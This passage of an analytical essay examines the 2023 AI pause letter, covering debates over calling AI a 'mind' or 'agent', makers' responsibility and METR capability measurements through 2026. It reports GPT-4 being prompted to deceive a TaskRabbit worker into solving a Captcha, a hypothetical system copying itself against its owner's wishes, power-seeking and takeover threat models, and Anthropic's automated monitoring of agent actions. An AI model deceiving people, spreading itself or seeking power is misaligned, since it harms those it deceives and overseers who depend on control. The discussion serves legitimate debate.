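Even if Good had taken his whole idea from a magazine story, his inference would be just as strong. To reject it, a critic would have to deny a premise, for instance by arguing that each improvement is harder to find than the last, so the intelligence explosion would stall.

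The charge has more force against people's confidence in the claim. The letter's third question gives no reasons why minds might replace us, so readers must supply their own, and a reader who has seen enough films can imagine a scene instead of a reason. According to the Royal Society, such scenes are common because stories need conflict, a perfect world makes a dull plot, and studios finance films that resemble earlier successes. None of these reasons concerns computers. If people find the claim plausible because they have met it so often on screen, their confidence comes from how films are made and is not evidence about machines. Nor is the number of people who sign a letter, to the extent that they signed for that reason.

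There is little direct evidence that fiction has this effect. When Cave and colleagues asked people to describe AI to a friend, a quarter of the 622 who answered mentioned robots, but only 14 mentioned fiction, which the researchers thought too few to draw conclusions from. They were also surprised that people with lower incomes and less education were less familiar with the uprising idea than others (39% against 47%), although British tabloids often illustrate AI stories with the Terminator. Familiar imagery may still influence people who never name a film, but the survey did not compare readers who had seen such imagery with readers who had not.

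According to the Royal Society report, false fears can draw debate away from issues such as bias and privacy, and can lead governments to regulate the wrong things. But some workshop participants thought that fear of nuclear technology had helped, because it led researchers to build safety into their working culture early.

### Fiction as a reason to dismiss a warning

Familiar stories can also make a warning sound sillier than it is. City A.M.'s *Malevolent superintelligence?* attacked the philosopher Nick Bostrom for his example of a machine that uses up the world's resources making paperclips. The columnist called it "very early science fiction", taken from *The Sorcerer's Apprentice*, a poem of 1797. Wiener had used the same fable to explain how a machine could do harm by carrying out its instructions. He chose it because it resembles the argument, so the resemblance cannot count against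 the argument.

Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase "sci-fi worries" carries some of the same risk, but their case against a pause was practical and did not depend on whether the imagery came from science fiction. They thought containment would fail because language models cost far less to build than nuclear weapons, and a version of Meta's LLaMA model could already run on a 2020 laptop.

The City A.M. columnist also wrote that Bostrom expects intelligent machines to "be hostile to us". But the paperclip machine is indifferent to us, like the apprentice's broom, and the example depends on that indifference. The columnist took the malice from the more familiar story and then dismissed the warning for containing it. The letter's phrase "nonhuman minds" invites the same misreading, because people expect minds to have motives.

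## Whether a machine can properly be called a mind or an agent

Critics of the 2023 letter think calling a machine a "mind" or an "agent" implies far too much. They argue that words such as "think", "understand" and "decide" imply that something has understanding and intentions, whereas chatbots are statistical text generators that companies build and sell. In their view, the words therefore mislead people about what chatbots are and who is responsible for them.

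If both premises are true, they support the conclusion about what chatbots are. The conclusion about who is responsible for chatbots needs a further premise, that the maker of an agent is not responsible for it.

### Wishful mnemonics

Bender and Inie (2026), in *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'*, trace the objection to describing machines in mental terms to the computer scientist Drew McDermott. In 1976 he criticised "wishful mnemonics", the names that researchers gave to parts of their programs in the hope that the parts would live up to them. McDermott wrote that a researcher who calls a program's main loop "UNDERSTAND" is "merely begging the question" and may mislead a lot of people, "most prominently himself". He advised the researcher to call the loop "G0034" instead, and then see whether he could convince anyone that it implements some part of understanding.

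McDermott put the burden of proof on the researcher, who he wrote begs the question "until proven innocent". A program could therefore one day earn a name that implies a mind, by persuading people who did not know what its author had called it. Bender and Inie are stricter, writing that even the most flawless execution of a task we associate with intelligence does not make a system intelligent.

Bender (2026), in the encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence*, gives the main reason for the harder line. People understand a text by asking what this author, with these beliefs and this audience, must have been trying to convey, rather than by simply unpacking a meaning from the words, so they have to imagine a mind behind the text. This works well enough with human authors, but readers do the same with a machine that produces fluent sentences and end up "imagining a mind that isn't there".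 Her example is ELIZA, a program Joseph Weizenbaum published in 1966 that followed simple rules to turn a user's statements back into questions. Weizenbaum expected that anyone who saw the rules would realise the program understood nothing, but his secretary asked him to leave the room so that he would not see her conversations with it.

Readers would imagine a mind behind fluent text whether or not there was one. This explains well why such text is poor evidence of a mind, but it does not show that no machine could have one. It also does not address other kinds of evidence, such as a program's record at chess.

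Bender and Inie identify several kinds of misleading wording. They advise writers to describe what people use a system to do, often including its input and output, and to write that a model is "good for" a job, because "good at" suggests that it has skills. The last column of the table applies this advice to each kind of wording.

| Kind of wording | Their examples | Their objection | A rewording on their advice |
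|---|---|---|---|
| Thought and feeling | "think", "understand", "reasoning", "ignore" | Implies cognition; "ignore" implies that the system could have paid attention | "The output left out the second instruction." |
| The system as actor | "ChatGPT helps the students", "co-write" | Hides the people who build and use the system | "Students use ChatGPT to produce summaries." |
| Communication | "asked", "told", "lied" | Implies an intention to communicate | "I typed in a question, and the output was false." |
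| Relationship | "friend", "therapist" | The feelings go in only one direction | "She used the chatbot for comfort." |

The objection to describing AI systems as actors is the weakest of the four. One of Bender and Inie's examples is "AI systems need more and more power every year", which no more implies that AI systems have minds than "cars need petrol" implies that cars do. Bender and Inie also make the machine the subject when they write that chatbots "are outputting text". Such wording can be true even when it obscures a company's role.

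### Treating AI as a tool

The critics' alternative is to call AI a tool. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, made this case in *The New Yorker* in April 2023, a few weeks after the letter. He thought treating AI as a tool, not a creature, was most practical because people who mythologise a technology are more likely to operate it badly. He described large language models as a collaboration among the people whose work goes into them.

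The Oxford Internet Institute's *AI is not an agent, AI is a tool* takes a similar view, based on a definition of an agent as something that acts with forethought. In the tool framing, the person is the agent and uses AI to act on something for their own purposes. The article describes AI as a tool that "should remain firmly under human control", which is a recommendation. Someone can make that recommendation and also fear that companies are about to build something other than a tool, which is close to what many of the letter's defenders feared.

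The definition also has a drawback. If only a being with forethought counts as an agent, and forethought requires a human kind of mind, then no machine will ever be an agent, whatever it does. A system that copied itself to other computers against its owner's wishes would still count as a tool, even though it would be a problem for its owner.

### Chess programs and the intentional stance

The signers' allies answer that they use "agent" in its functional sense, which requires no experiences or intentions like ours. The philosopher Daniel Dennett laid the groundwork for this use half a century earlier. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he asked how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its moves, and distinguished three approaches, which he called stances.

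From the physical stance, the player predicts the machine's move from its physical state and the laws of nature. This would work in principle, but would take an absurd amount of labour. From the design stance, the player follows the program's instructions and assumes that each part does its job. Dennett thought that the best chess programs of 1971 were already too complex for even their own designers to predict in this way. From the intentional stance, the player predicts that the machine will make the most rational move, given the goal of checkmate, the rules of chess and the machine's information about the board.

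Suppose you leave your queen undefended where a chess computer's bishop can take it. You expect the bishop to take the queen, even if you have never seen the program's code, because you treat the machine as if it wanted to win and knew where the pieces stood. You will usually be right. You will be wrong if the program has a fault, or if you have set a trap and misjudged how many moves ahead the program searches.

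Dennett did not claim that the computer really has beliefs and desires. He wrote that our calculation will be the same whether we call what we ascribe to it beliefs, "belief-analogues" or "Intentional whatnots". The Intentional stance also does not depend on what the machine is made of, whether it is conscious, or whether it belongs to the community of moral agents. He called describing creatures unlike us in this way "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing", because it transfers only rationality, perception and action to them, not our hopes or pleasures. He considered the choice of stance practical, and wrote that anyone may "refuse to adopt the Intentional stance toward the computer, and accept its checkmates".

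Dennett recommended the intentional stance where prediction from the design or the physics is impractical, so the stance need not make agents of far too many things. A thermostat behaves as if it wanted the room at a certain temperature, but anybody can predict its behaviour from its design, so talk of its wishes adds nothing.

A harder problem is that the stance does not always predict well. A user who treats a chatbot as a well-informed helper will not expect it to cite books that do not exist, as chatbots have often done. Someone who thinks of it as a program that produces likely sequences of words will be less surprised. This restates DAIR's worry about uncritical trust in Dennett's terms, and it gives the critics a better argument than the claim that mental words are always false. Mental words can usefully help people predict a system, but they are harmful when they lead people to expect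 a competence it lacks.

Dennett also noted that people can change stance with their role. Someone playing against a computer adopts the intentional stance, someone redesigning it the design stance, and someone repairing it the physical stance. The 2023 letter's warning about what future systems might do to us required the intentional stance, but the design stance is the natural one for its demands about what laboratories should build.

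### Competence without consciousness

Stuart Russell, whom the institute consulted on the letter, uses chess to explain why the danger does not depend on consciousness. In his book *Human Compatible* (2019), he imagines a program that will form and carry out a plan to destroy the human race, just as a chess program forms and carries out a plan to beat its opponent. Learning that the program is also conscious would not change this prediction, because what matters is its competence.

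*A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking* makes this view of "trying" more exact. An AI system counts as trying to take over the world only if it chooses a plan partly because it predicts that the plan will lead towards takeover. A chess program passes the equivalent test for checkmate, because it chooses a move partly by searching ahead to predict where the move leads. A hurricane fails the test however much damage it does, because it does not predict anything. The definition uses "choosing" and "predicting" in a sense that engineers could in principle check by examining how a system arrives at its output.

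The writer Venkatesh Rao, in *Beyond Hyperanthropomorphism*, denies that competence is enough to make a machine a mind or an agent. He accepts that killer drones, faulty software updates and trading algorithms are dangerous, but calls these normal engineering risks. He rejects a special fear of AI, which he thinks people reach by imagining "super" versions of human traits, such as intentionality and general intelligence, that nobody has properly defined. He says such words only refer to something if there is something it is like to be the entity, as there presumably is for a salamander. He argues that people skip this condition and extrapolate from a feature they can measure, such as how many moves ahead a program looks, although a printed bus timetable could also be described as thinking a thousand moves ahead.

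The functional definition excludes the timetable without appeal to subjective experience, because the timetable lists the same departures when the road is closed, whereas a chess program changes its move when its opponent does. Rao's objection about extrapolation is stronger. Skill at Go, a closed game, is weak evidence that a system could pursue an outcome in the outside world, where the rules are not fixed. But that objection concerns competence, and somebody could answer it by showing what the systems can do, without establishing that they have experiences.

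Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Nate Soares, who heads it, describe two opposite mistakes in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, on the If Anyone Builds It website for their 2025 book. Anthropomorphism is thinking about AI as if it were human, and they use "mechanomorphism" for thinking about it as if it were a "mere machine". They reject arguments of both kinds even when they agree with the conclusion. For example, they call it anthropomorphic to claim that AI systems will turn on us because they resent working without pay, and mechanomorphic to claim that a system will blindly carry out its task until it has wiped us out, never knowing that we wanted something else. They argue that a system good at predicting the world would know what its operators meant, but the danger is that this knowledge would have no influence on what it does.

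Yudkowsky and Soares's main example is the chess champion Garry Kasparov. In 1989 he said, "A machine will always remain a machine, that is to say a tool", and that no machine would ever beat him. In 1996 the IBM computer Deep Blue gave up a pawn against him in what he called "a wonderful and extremely human move", and in 1997 it won their match. Deep Blue had no passion for chess and judged positions crudely, but it found its moves by searching through enormous numbers of them. Yudkowsky and Soares think Kasparov had imagined a human player without intuition, when the machine was playing well by a different method. They conclude that a system can behave as though it "wants to win" without feeling anything.

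Deep Blue's victory over Kasparov is good evidence against inferring a machine's limits from the fact that it is a machine. But Deep Blue was a tool, as Kasparov said, which IBM built to win chess matches. The critics can therefore go on calling AI a tool, provided they do not infer from the word that AI cannot outdo people at something.

Yudkowsky and Soares reject some of the same language as the critics. They think, as Bender would, that it is a mistake to imagine a vengeful machine. Unlike the critics, they think the warning about AI risk still holds if machines are not vengeful.

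Aguirre applies the functional view to the companies. His 2025 essay *Control Inversion* is about AI agents that would "absorb power, not grant it", and his longer essay *Keep the Future Human* makes the same argument. He writes that companies and nations are racing because they believe that intelligence is power, and each expects to be the best holder of that power. He thinks they are wrong because no human institution could reliably control a superintelligence. In his view, a company that believes it is acquiring an instrument would lose control to it.

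This claim does not require the system to have a mind. The word "absorb" also applies to mindless things such as sponges, and "agent" can have its functional sense here. The claim does require evidence that people could not keep control of such a system, which a definition of "agent" cannot provide.

### Glosslighting

Critics reply that it is easy to define "agent" modestly in a philosophy paper, but the public never sees the definition. *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni, 2026) names this practice "glosslighting", a blend of "glossary" and "gaslight". The paper defines it as using technically redefined or ambiguous terms to evoke a familiar, often emotionally powerful meaning, while remaining able to deny that meaning by retreating to a specialised one.

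"Agent" is one of their examples. In everyday and philosophical use, an agent is an autonomous being that pursues goals and can deliberate, form intentions and sometimes bear moral responsibility. In technical use, it is typically a program that maps inputs to outputs, possibly with a reward signal or a loop. Google describes its AI agents as systems that "show reasoning, planning, and memory" and have some autonomy to make decisions, which suggests the everyday meaning. Under closer questioning, an "agentic" system turns out to be a loop that generates text, calls software tools, stores the intermediate results and repeats until it meets a stopping condition.

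A clearer case is the well-known paper "Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models", about a technique in which a language model produces intermediate text before its final answer. The title states that the technique elicits reasoning, but the researchers wrote that they left open whether the network was "actually 'reasoning'". Someone who reads only the title misses this caveat, which can be used to answer anyone who objects to the claim.

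Rao had made a similar accusation against people who fear AI. He called it a motte-and-bailey, after the medieval castle whose defenders lived in a courtyard and withdrew to a fortified mound when attacked. In his account, these writers use "intention" uncontroversially for a thermostat, then use the same word for an inscrutable god-like machine.

LaCroix and colleagues argue that a term can be "strategic" when its misleading effects are foreseeable and institutions reward its use, even if the speaker sincerely means the narrow definition and is not lying. They hold that scare quotes and footnotes do not remove the speaker's responsibility, because people still misunderstand the term. They accept that "agent" has a legitimate technical history in robotics and decision theory, and that metaphors can help science. Ideas about reward and learning passed from psychology into computing and then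 into neuroscience, where they helped to explain the behaviour of dopamine neurons. They object to the effects of the vocabulary when it is used outside specialist circles.

This is a fair description of much marketing, but it is a weaker argument about whether AI systems are agents. A system that runs as a loop can still be an agent in the functional sense, as a chess program is when it repeatedly generates and scores moves. Since the accusation does not require intent to mislead, it could also apply to most technical terms with an everyday meaning, such as a computer's "memory". LaCroix and colleagues would answer that "memory" misleads fewer people about less important things, which makes the difference one of degree.

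Retreating to a narrow meaning of a word is a fault in an argument only if the argument was persuasive because of the broad meaning. McDermott's test can check this by replacing the suggestive word in an argument for the danger of AI with "G0034" and seeing whether the argument still convinces. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) sets out three premises that it describes as plausible but not certain: there will be strong incentives to build powerful AI agents; it is probably harder to build perfectly controlled agents than imperfectly controlled ones, which companies may be tempted to deploy anyway; and some of the imperfectly controlled agents will deliberately seek power over humans.

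Let "G0034" stand for a system that selects actions which tend to bring about some outcome. The premises about incentives and control lose nothing when restated with this term. The premise about seeking power becomes the claim that some G0034s will select actions that give them control over people, because such control tends to help bring about their outcomes. This claim is intelligible and may be true, but it is easier to see that it needs evidence, because "seek power" gains some plausibility from what we know of ambitious people. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* also notes, in parentheses, that many influential humans desire power for its own sake. That remark cannot be restated in terms of G0034s, because it is about humans. By the standard that Yudkowsky and Soares set, it would count as anthropomorphic support for a conclusion they share.

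### Whether "nonhuman minds" survives the functional reading

On the functional reading, "nonhuman minds that might eventually outsmart us" would mean something like "systems that might become better than us at choosing actions that bring about outcomes". "Outsmart" keeps most of its usual meaning, since one can say that Deep Blue outsmarted Kasparov at chess without crediting it with an inner life.

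The word "minds" is harder to defend. Dennett's account is the best support for the functional reading, but he did not think his chess computer was an adequate model of "Mind". He called its rationality "pinched and artificial". He was willing to predict a machine's behaviour as though it had beliefs and desires, but he used "Mind" for something richer.

Philosophers disagree about whether any program could have a mind in the richer sense. John Searle argued in 1980 that none could. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese sitting in a room and following rules for manipulating Chinese characters, so well that people outside think the replies come from a Chinese speaker. The person understands none of it, and Searle concluded that a computer following a program would not understand anything either. If he is right, the critics are justified in refusing the word "mind". But his argument gives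 no reassurance about competence, because the room replies just as well without understanding, and with equally good rules for chess it would still win.

Some people close to the institute do use "mind" in a thin sense. If Anyone Builds It uses the phrase "a mind like Deep Blue's" but says on the same page that Deep Blue had no passion for chess, so readers of that page cannot be misled for long. By contrast, Aguirre (2025), in an introduction for the general public, warned that humanity is "on the brink of developing artificial minds that could exceed our own" without defining "minds". The 2023 letter did not define the word either, so its readers had only the everyday meaning to rely on.

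This is close to what LaCroix and colleagues call glosslighting. The institute evoked the everyday meaning in the letter, and its staff then answered the critics with a claim about performance. The staff had held that view before the letter, so they did not invent it to escape criticism, but the definition of glosslighting does not depend on the speaker's sincerity. "Agent" can work in the functional sense, because the technical sense is old and many people outside philosophy already speak of cleaning agents and estate agents without imagining the same thing. "Nonhuman minds" works in that sense only for readers who already know what the institute meant by it.

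### From "it is an agent" to "its maker is excused"

The critics' conclusion about responsibility is harder to support. Bender and Inie write that human-like language portrays a world in which the people who develop AI systems are not held accountable for what the systems produce. LaCroix and colleagues note that people normally consider agents, in the everyday sense, morally responsible. Together, these claims suggest an inference that excuses the maker. The system is an agent, agents are responsible for what they do, and if the system is responsible for a harm, its maker is not.

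The inference from "the system selects actions" to "the system is to blame" fails in two places. First, the premise that agents answer for what they do is true of adult humans but not of everything that selects actions. Dennett's example was a mouse that can see a cat in one direction and cheese in the other. We predict that the mouse will go for the cheese by crediting it with beliefs and desires, but nobody blames the mouse for taking it. Second, the inference shifts from the functional meaning of "agent" to the everyday one, which LaCroix and colleagues warn against.

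It is also false that a maker stops being responsible once the agent is responsible. An employee who cheats a customer is fully responsible, but the employer may have to answer to the customer as well. One party can gain responsibility without another losing it. Animals cannot be held responsible, so their keepers must answer for all the harm they do. If anything, agency increases what the keeper owes. Someone who keeps a tiger has to take more care than someone who keeps a hammer, because a tiger can do harm on its own.

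A company might instead argue that it lacked control. We hold people responsible for what they do with a hammer because they control it. If an AI system does something that nobody foresaw or could have stopped, the company could claim that nobody is responsible.

This excuse is weak from anyone who was warned. A man who lets a dangerous dog off the lead cannot excuse himself by saying that the dog chose whom to bite. The institute warned in the 2023 letter that nobody could reliably control such systems, and the heads of three leading AI companies signed the extinction statement. Whatever their effect on readers, these texts make it harder for the companies to claim that they did not know the risks.

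The plea has more force for a small firm that buys an AI system and gets no warning about an unusual fault. But a drug company could make the same plea about a side effect that no trial could have revealed, and a drug is not an agent. Both companies are excused because they did not know about the problem. Agency can make such ignorance more common, because a system that searches for ways to reach an outcome will sometimes find one that nobody thought of. But a company that knows this about its product also knows that it should test the product thoroughly before selling it.

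The more careful critics do not claim that the maker is excused. Bender writes that software makes accountability harder to trace, "though no less present". She draws on the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who in 1996 identified four things that obscure accountability: the many people involved in making and using a system, software licences that deny liability, the acceptance of bugs as normal, and the tendency to blame the computer. Only the last has much to do with agent wording. The acceptance of bugs relies on the language of tools, since people forgive faults in a product that they would not forgive in a person. LaCroix and colleagues complain that developers now call a system "misaligned" where programmers used to admit to a bug. If Nissenbaum is right, going back to "bug" would not add much accountability.

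Naming a person does not guarantee accountability. Bender cites Madeleine Elish's idea of the "moral crumple zone". The person nearest to an accident, such as the safety driver in a test of a self-driving car, can absorb the blame and protect the company, as a car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash and protects the passengers. "The safety driver failed to stop the car" would satisfy a rule against describing machines as agents because its subject is a person. Yet it could mislead readers about responsibility more than "the car failed to stop", because readers of the second sentence may still ask who made the car.

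Bender's best example of a machine used as an excuse is Diella, a chatbot for citizens' services in Albania. In September 2025 the prime minister, Edi Rama, announced that it would count as a cabinet minister and make decisions on public tenders, to avoid corruption. Bender objects that such decisions almost certainly require judgement, and that the people elected to make them were shirking their duty. Here the title of minister helped move a decision away from people. But Rama chose to award the title, so anyone who dislikes the results knows to question him. Experiments would be needed to show whether readers in general blame companies less when a machine is the subject of the sentence, and courts decide what companies owe in law.

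### Agency as something developers choose to build

AI systems differ from dogs and employees in a way that counts against the companies. Developers decide how much an AI system can do without asking anyone, whereas an owner does not design a dog's instincts. *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) speaks of "the choice to create agents much more intelligent than we are", and compares it to chimpanzees deciding whether to build humans, a decision they would have good reason to hesitate over. The paper is one of the fuller arguments that AI agents could escape human control, but it still describes creating them as a human decision.

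In 2025, Bengio and colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that would explain the world from observations and answer questions about it without pursuing goals in the world. One part would produce theories and another would use them to answer questions, and both would keep track of their uncertainty. The system could also check AI agents by estimating whether an action they propose would cause harm. A non-agentic design makes sense as an alternative only if developers can choose to leave agency out.

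The idea had circulated informally before. *Against agents as an approach to aligned transformative AI*, a forum post written in thirty minutes, called for "humans to ultimately supply the volition" and suggested that agents were not strictly necessary for systems with transformative capabilities. Its version of the tool view is more hopeful than Lanier's, and it treats being a tool as a property that a system may lose if its designers are careless.

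Leaving agency out may be difficult. If an AI agent is a language model inside a loop, as LaCroix and colleagues describe it, then anyone with access to a model that only answers questions can build the loop around it. The model's developers would then share responsibility with whoever added the loop, in proportion to how easy they had made it. Developers also face strong commercial pressure to build agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026), a University of Michigan working paper, cites a survey by IBM and Morning Consult in which 99% of 1,000 developers of AI for businesses were exploring or developing AI agents. "Exploring" may mean very little, but the figure suggests that few companies in the field are avoiding agents on principle.

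The working paper uses "agency" for a kind of process and "agent" for a system whose internal architecture makes it capable of that process. On this usage too, somebody has to build the architecture and decide how much autonomy the system has. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, distinguishes five levels by whether the user is an operator, a collaborator, a consultant, an approver or an observer. A company that sells a product in which the user only observes has decided that nobody will approve each step, so if a step does harm, "the agent did it" refers to a product the company chose to sell in that form.

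Some writers think the choice between agent and tool is too simple. *Behind the Paper*, a short article on the philosophy of AI agents, starts from the idea that people, AI systems and the institutions that delegate tasks to them can share in an action. This idea suits harms with several causes, such as bad advice from a chatbot that a bank set up badly and a regulator failed to check. It also risks the problem of many hands, in which so many parties share in an action that nobody answers for it. An account of shared action therefore has to specify what each party decided.

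Lazar and colleagues write that the history of technology so far suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control a technology and use it to accumulate power and wealth. They warn against "Prometheans" who want to profit from bringing people fire and also be trusted as the firefighters. They argue that if the industry leaders who signed the extinction statement really believe that existing AI systems or their immediate successors could wipe out humanity, those leaders should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments.

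The historical argument supports their suspicion of the companies well. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will stay under the companies' control, because past technologies, such as the steam engine and the telephone, did not select actions to bring about an outcome. Lazar and colleagues fear that the companies will get the power they are racing for, and Aguirre fears that they will lose it to the systems they build. In either case the companies decide to build the systems, so both sides can name the companies without weakening their arguments. The two sides disagree about whether the companies could still control the systems afterwards, which depends on how the systems behave.

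## Whether AI systems now do what the letter described

In its 2023 letter, the Future of Life Institute wrote that AI systems were "now becoming human-competitive at general tasks" and asked about minds that "might eventually" outnumber, outsmart, obsolete and replace us. Critics thought both passages overstated what the technology can do. Tests of GPT-4 can settle the first claim fairly well. The second is a forecast, so the only way to check it is to look at what companies have built since.

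### Criti-hype and the institute's reply

Narayanan and Kapoor concentrated on the first claim. In AI Snake Oil they noted that the institute's source for it was OpenAI's own paper on GPT-4, which had been released amid hype about its scores on exams for lawyers and doctors. They thought that tests for humans reveal little about how useful a language model is in practice. Exams work for people because those who have one ability tend to have related ones. A law graduate who passes the bar exam can usually also interview a client and notice that a document is missing, so examiners need not test those skills. Nobody had shown that the same was true of GPT-4. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore accused the institute of criti-hype for taking OpenAI's claims at face value.

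Hanna and Bender went further in *AI Causes Real Harm*, published in *Scientific American*. They called much of the research from company laboratories "junk science" because outsiders cannot reproduce it and the companies hide the details as trade secrets. For example, OpenAI claimed that GPT-4 could solve problems absent from its training data, but nobody could check this because OpenAI would neither release nor describe the data. They also wrote that "text-synthesis machines" have no understanding of what their text means, "let alone the ability to reason", a claim that also covers GPT-4's successors.

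The institute's staff answered the charge of hype in their FAQs. They strengthened the letter's claim about current AI systems, saying these were no longer "becoming" human-competitive but were "already human-competitive at a very wide variety of tasks", though they offered no new measurements to support this. They were more careful about the future. They saw no natural law or technical barrier that rules out artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that can compete with the best humans at almost any task, so they assumed it was possible. They added, "Perhaps we, and many others, are wrong about this", but thought the consequences would be profound if they were right.

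That is a reasonable argument for caution, but it is weak evidence for the forecast. "We don't know their upper bound" is true even of a technology that is about to stall. The forecast also has no date, so no failure by any particular model could refute it. Critics could fairly have asked the institute what it expected to see, and by when.

### GPT-4 in March 2023

The best later evidence about GPT-4 comes from METR, a non-profit that tests what AI systems can do on their own. METR pays skilled people to complete software tasks, records how long they take, and has AI systems attempt the same tasks. It then fits a curve that relates a system's success rate to the time the tasks take people. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve predicts the system will succeed half the time. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives a 50% time horizon of 3.5 minutes for the March 2023 version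 of GPT-4.

GPT-4, which OpenAI promoted for its exam results, failed about half the time at software tasks that take a professional three or four minutes. This strongly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. GPT-4 could write a summary or answer an exam question faster than most people, and perhaps better, but "general tasks" usually involve several steps, and it tended to go wrong after a few of them.

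The FAQ's most dramatic example of GPT-4's ability has a similar problem. The institute's staff cited the system card, OpenAI's document on the model's training and failures, for an episode in which GPT-4 tricked a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit into solving a Captcha, a test that websites use to keep out bots. Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026) examines what is apparently the same story, as retold by Harari, who signed the letter. OpenAI had left the human testers' prompts and interventions out of the system card. The institute's staff were more accurate than OpenAI here, because they wrote that GPT-4 "could be prompted into" the trick.

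The critics were right about the present tense, then. But METR's later measurements show how quickly the present changed.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
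| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |

These figures are from January 2026. That March, METR corrected a statistical mistake, which lowered some of the recent figures by up to a fifth. The uncertainty intervals for the newest models are wide, partly because METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Neither problem is large enough to account for a rise from minutes to hours.

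### Outnumber

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed in September 2026 that about 30,000 AI agents were working on its main internal platform at any one time during August. The Business Times' *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* describes them as doing research and engineering. Anthropic almost certainly has fewer than 30,000 employees. OpenAI started tens of thousands of agents for a single set of tests in July. AI agents probably already outnumber staff at the leading laboratories.

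It is less clear what this number counts. The agents are copies of a few models, and each works on a task and then stops, so 30,000 agents are not separate individuals in the way that people are. The letter's verb applied to "minds", whereas these agents are software products. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which catalogues such products, makes the same reservation, using "autonomy" only for automation without a human in the loop, "rather than independent volition".

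Agents are also rare in most workplaces. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports an Anthropic analysis of how its customers use agents, which found that software engineering accounted for nearly half of agents' tool use through the company's public API.

Anthropic says that a monitoring program screens every action before an agent carries it out. The agents made more than a billion decisions in August, and the program blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 20,000 in total. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* adds that a second program flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, of which about 50 reach a person. The monitoring may work well, and a low rate of blocked actions is what one would expect if the agents mostly behave. But people read a tiny fraction of what the agents do, and software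 does most of the monitoring. By the company's own figures, "outnumber" describes Anthropic in 2026 fairly well if it means that there are too few people to check the machines' work.

### Outsmart

Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model, has the highest time horizon METR has published from its older set of tasks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* quotes METR's finding that the model's horizon was "at least" 16 hours. That is more than 250 times the horizon of GPT-4, which was released about three years earlier.

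METR warns against reading too much into such numbers. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes measurements above 16 hours as unreliable with the tasks METR used, because too few of them were long enough. The horizon measures the difficulty of tasks, so a 16-hour horizon doesn't mean that the model works unattended for 16 hours. The people whose times METR uses know little about the project beforehand, like new employees or freelancers, and someone who knew it well would be faster. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can mark them automatically. An agent's performance dropped substantially when METR's staff judged its work as a whole instead of running an automatic check.

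In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests. The title of the report, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), states part of the result. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the best models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

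Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports two tests of AI models' judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI systems, and its researchers found none of them useful. It also asked models to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Kapoor, who had accused the institute behind the letter of criti-hype three years earlier, welcomed the more creative tests and was not surprised by the result.

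The split between the two halves probably comes from how companies have improved their models. They have used reinforcement learning, in which a model makes many attempts at a task and training strengthens whatever led to success. This works well when a computer can check the answer immediately, as in mathematics and programming. It is much harder when nobody will know for months whether a research direction was worth choosing.

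In September 2026 Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the field, declared the hardest tier of its FrontierMath test saturated after GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*. Anthropic notes that AI systems also went from reproducing the results of published research about 20% of the time to saturating that test within fifteen months. However, reproducing a result is easier than deciding what to study. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents two unpublished research questions from the AI conference NeurIPS. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both results. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reports a much more basic weakness, an inability to tell the time, alongside success at the Mathematical Olympiad.

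In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the progress charts badly mislead people about real work. He uses data that OpenAI and Google have released on how their own staff use AI. He argues that the tasks AI can reliably complete inside OpenAI lengthened much more slowly from June to October 2026 than forecasts based on METR's charts would predict. He calls the real abilities "impressive but also dramatically inferior" to those forecasts. He acknowledges a gap in his argument, because Anthropic has not released comparable data.

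Naam's criticism is a newer version of Narayanan and Kapoor's. METR conceded part of it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, whose abstract acknowledges that "the real-world meaning of benchmark performance remains unclear". But the objection is now narrower. In 2023 it was reasonable to doubt that GPT-4 could do much of the work its exam scores implied, while the doubt in 2026 is about how far a large, measured ability extends beyond work that a computer can mark.

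Hanna and Bender's claim has held up less well. A system that proves theorems may or may not "reason" in their sense, but the word no longer helps predict which problems it will fail to solve. On problems whose answers can be checked, AI systems already do better than most people and sometimes better than experts. But outsmarting someone usually means beating a person who is trying to stop you, and tests with answer keys don't measure that.

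### Obsolete

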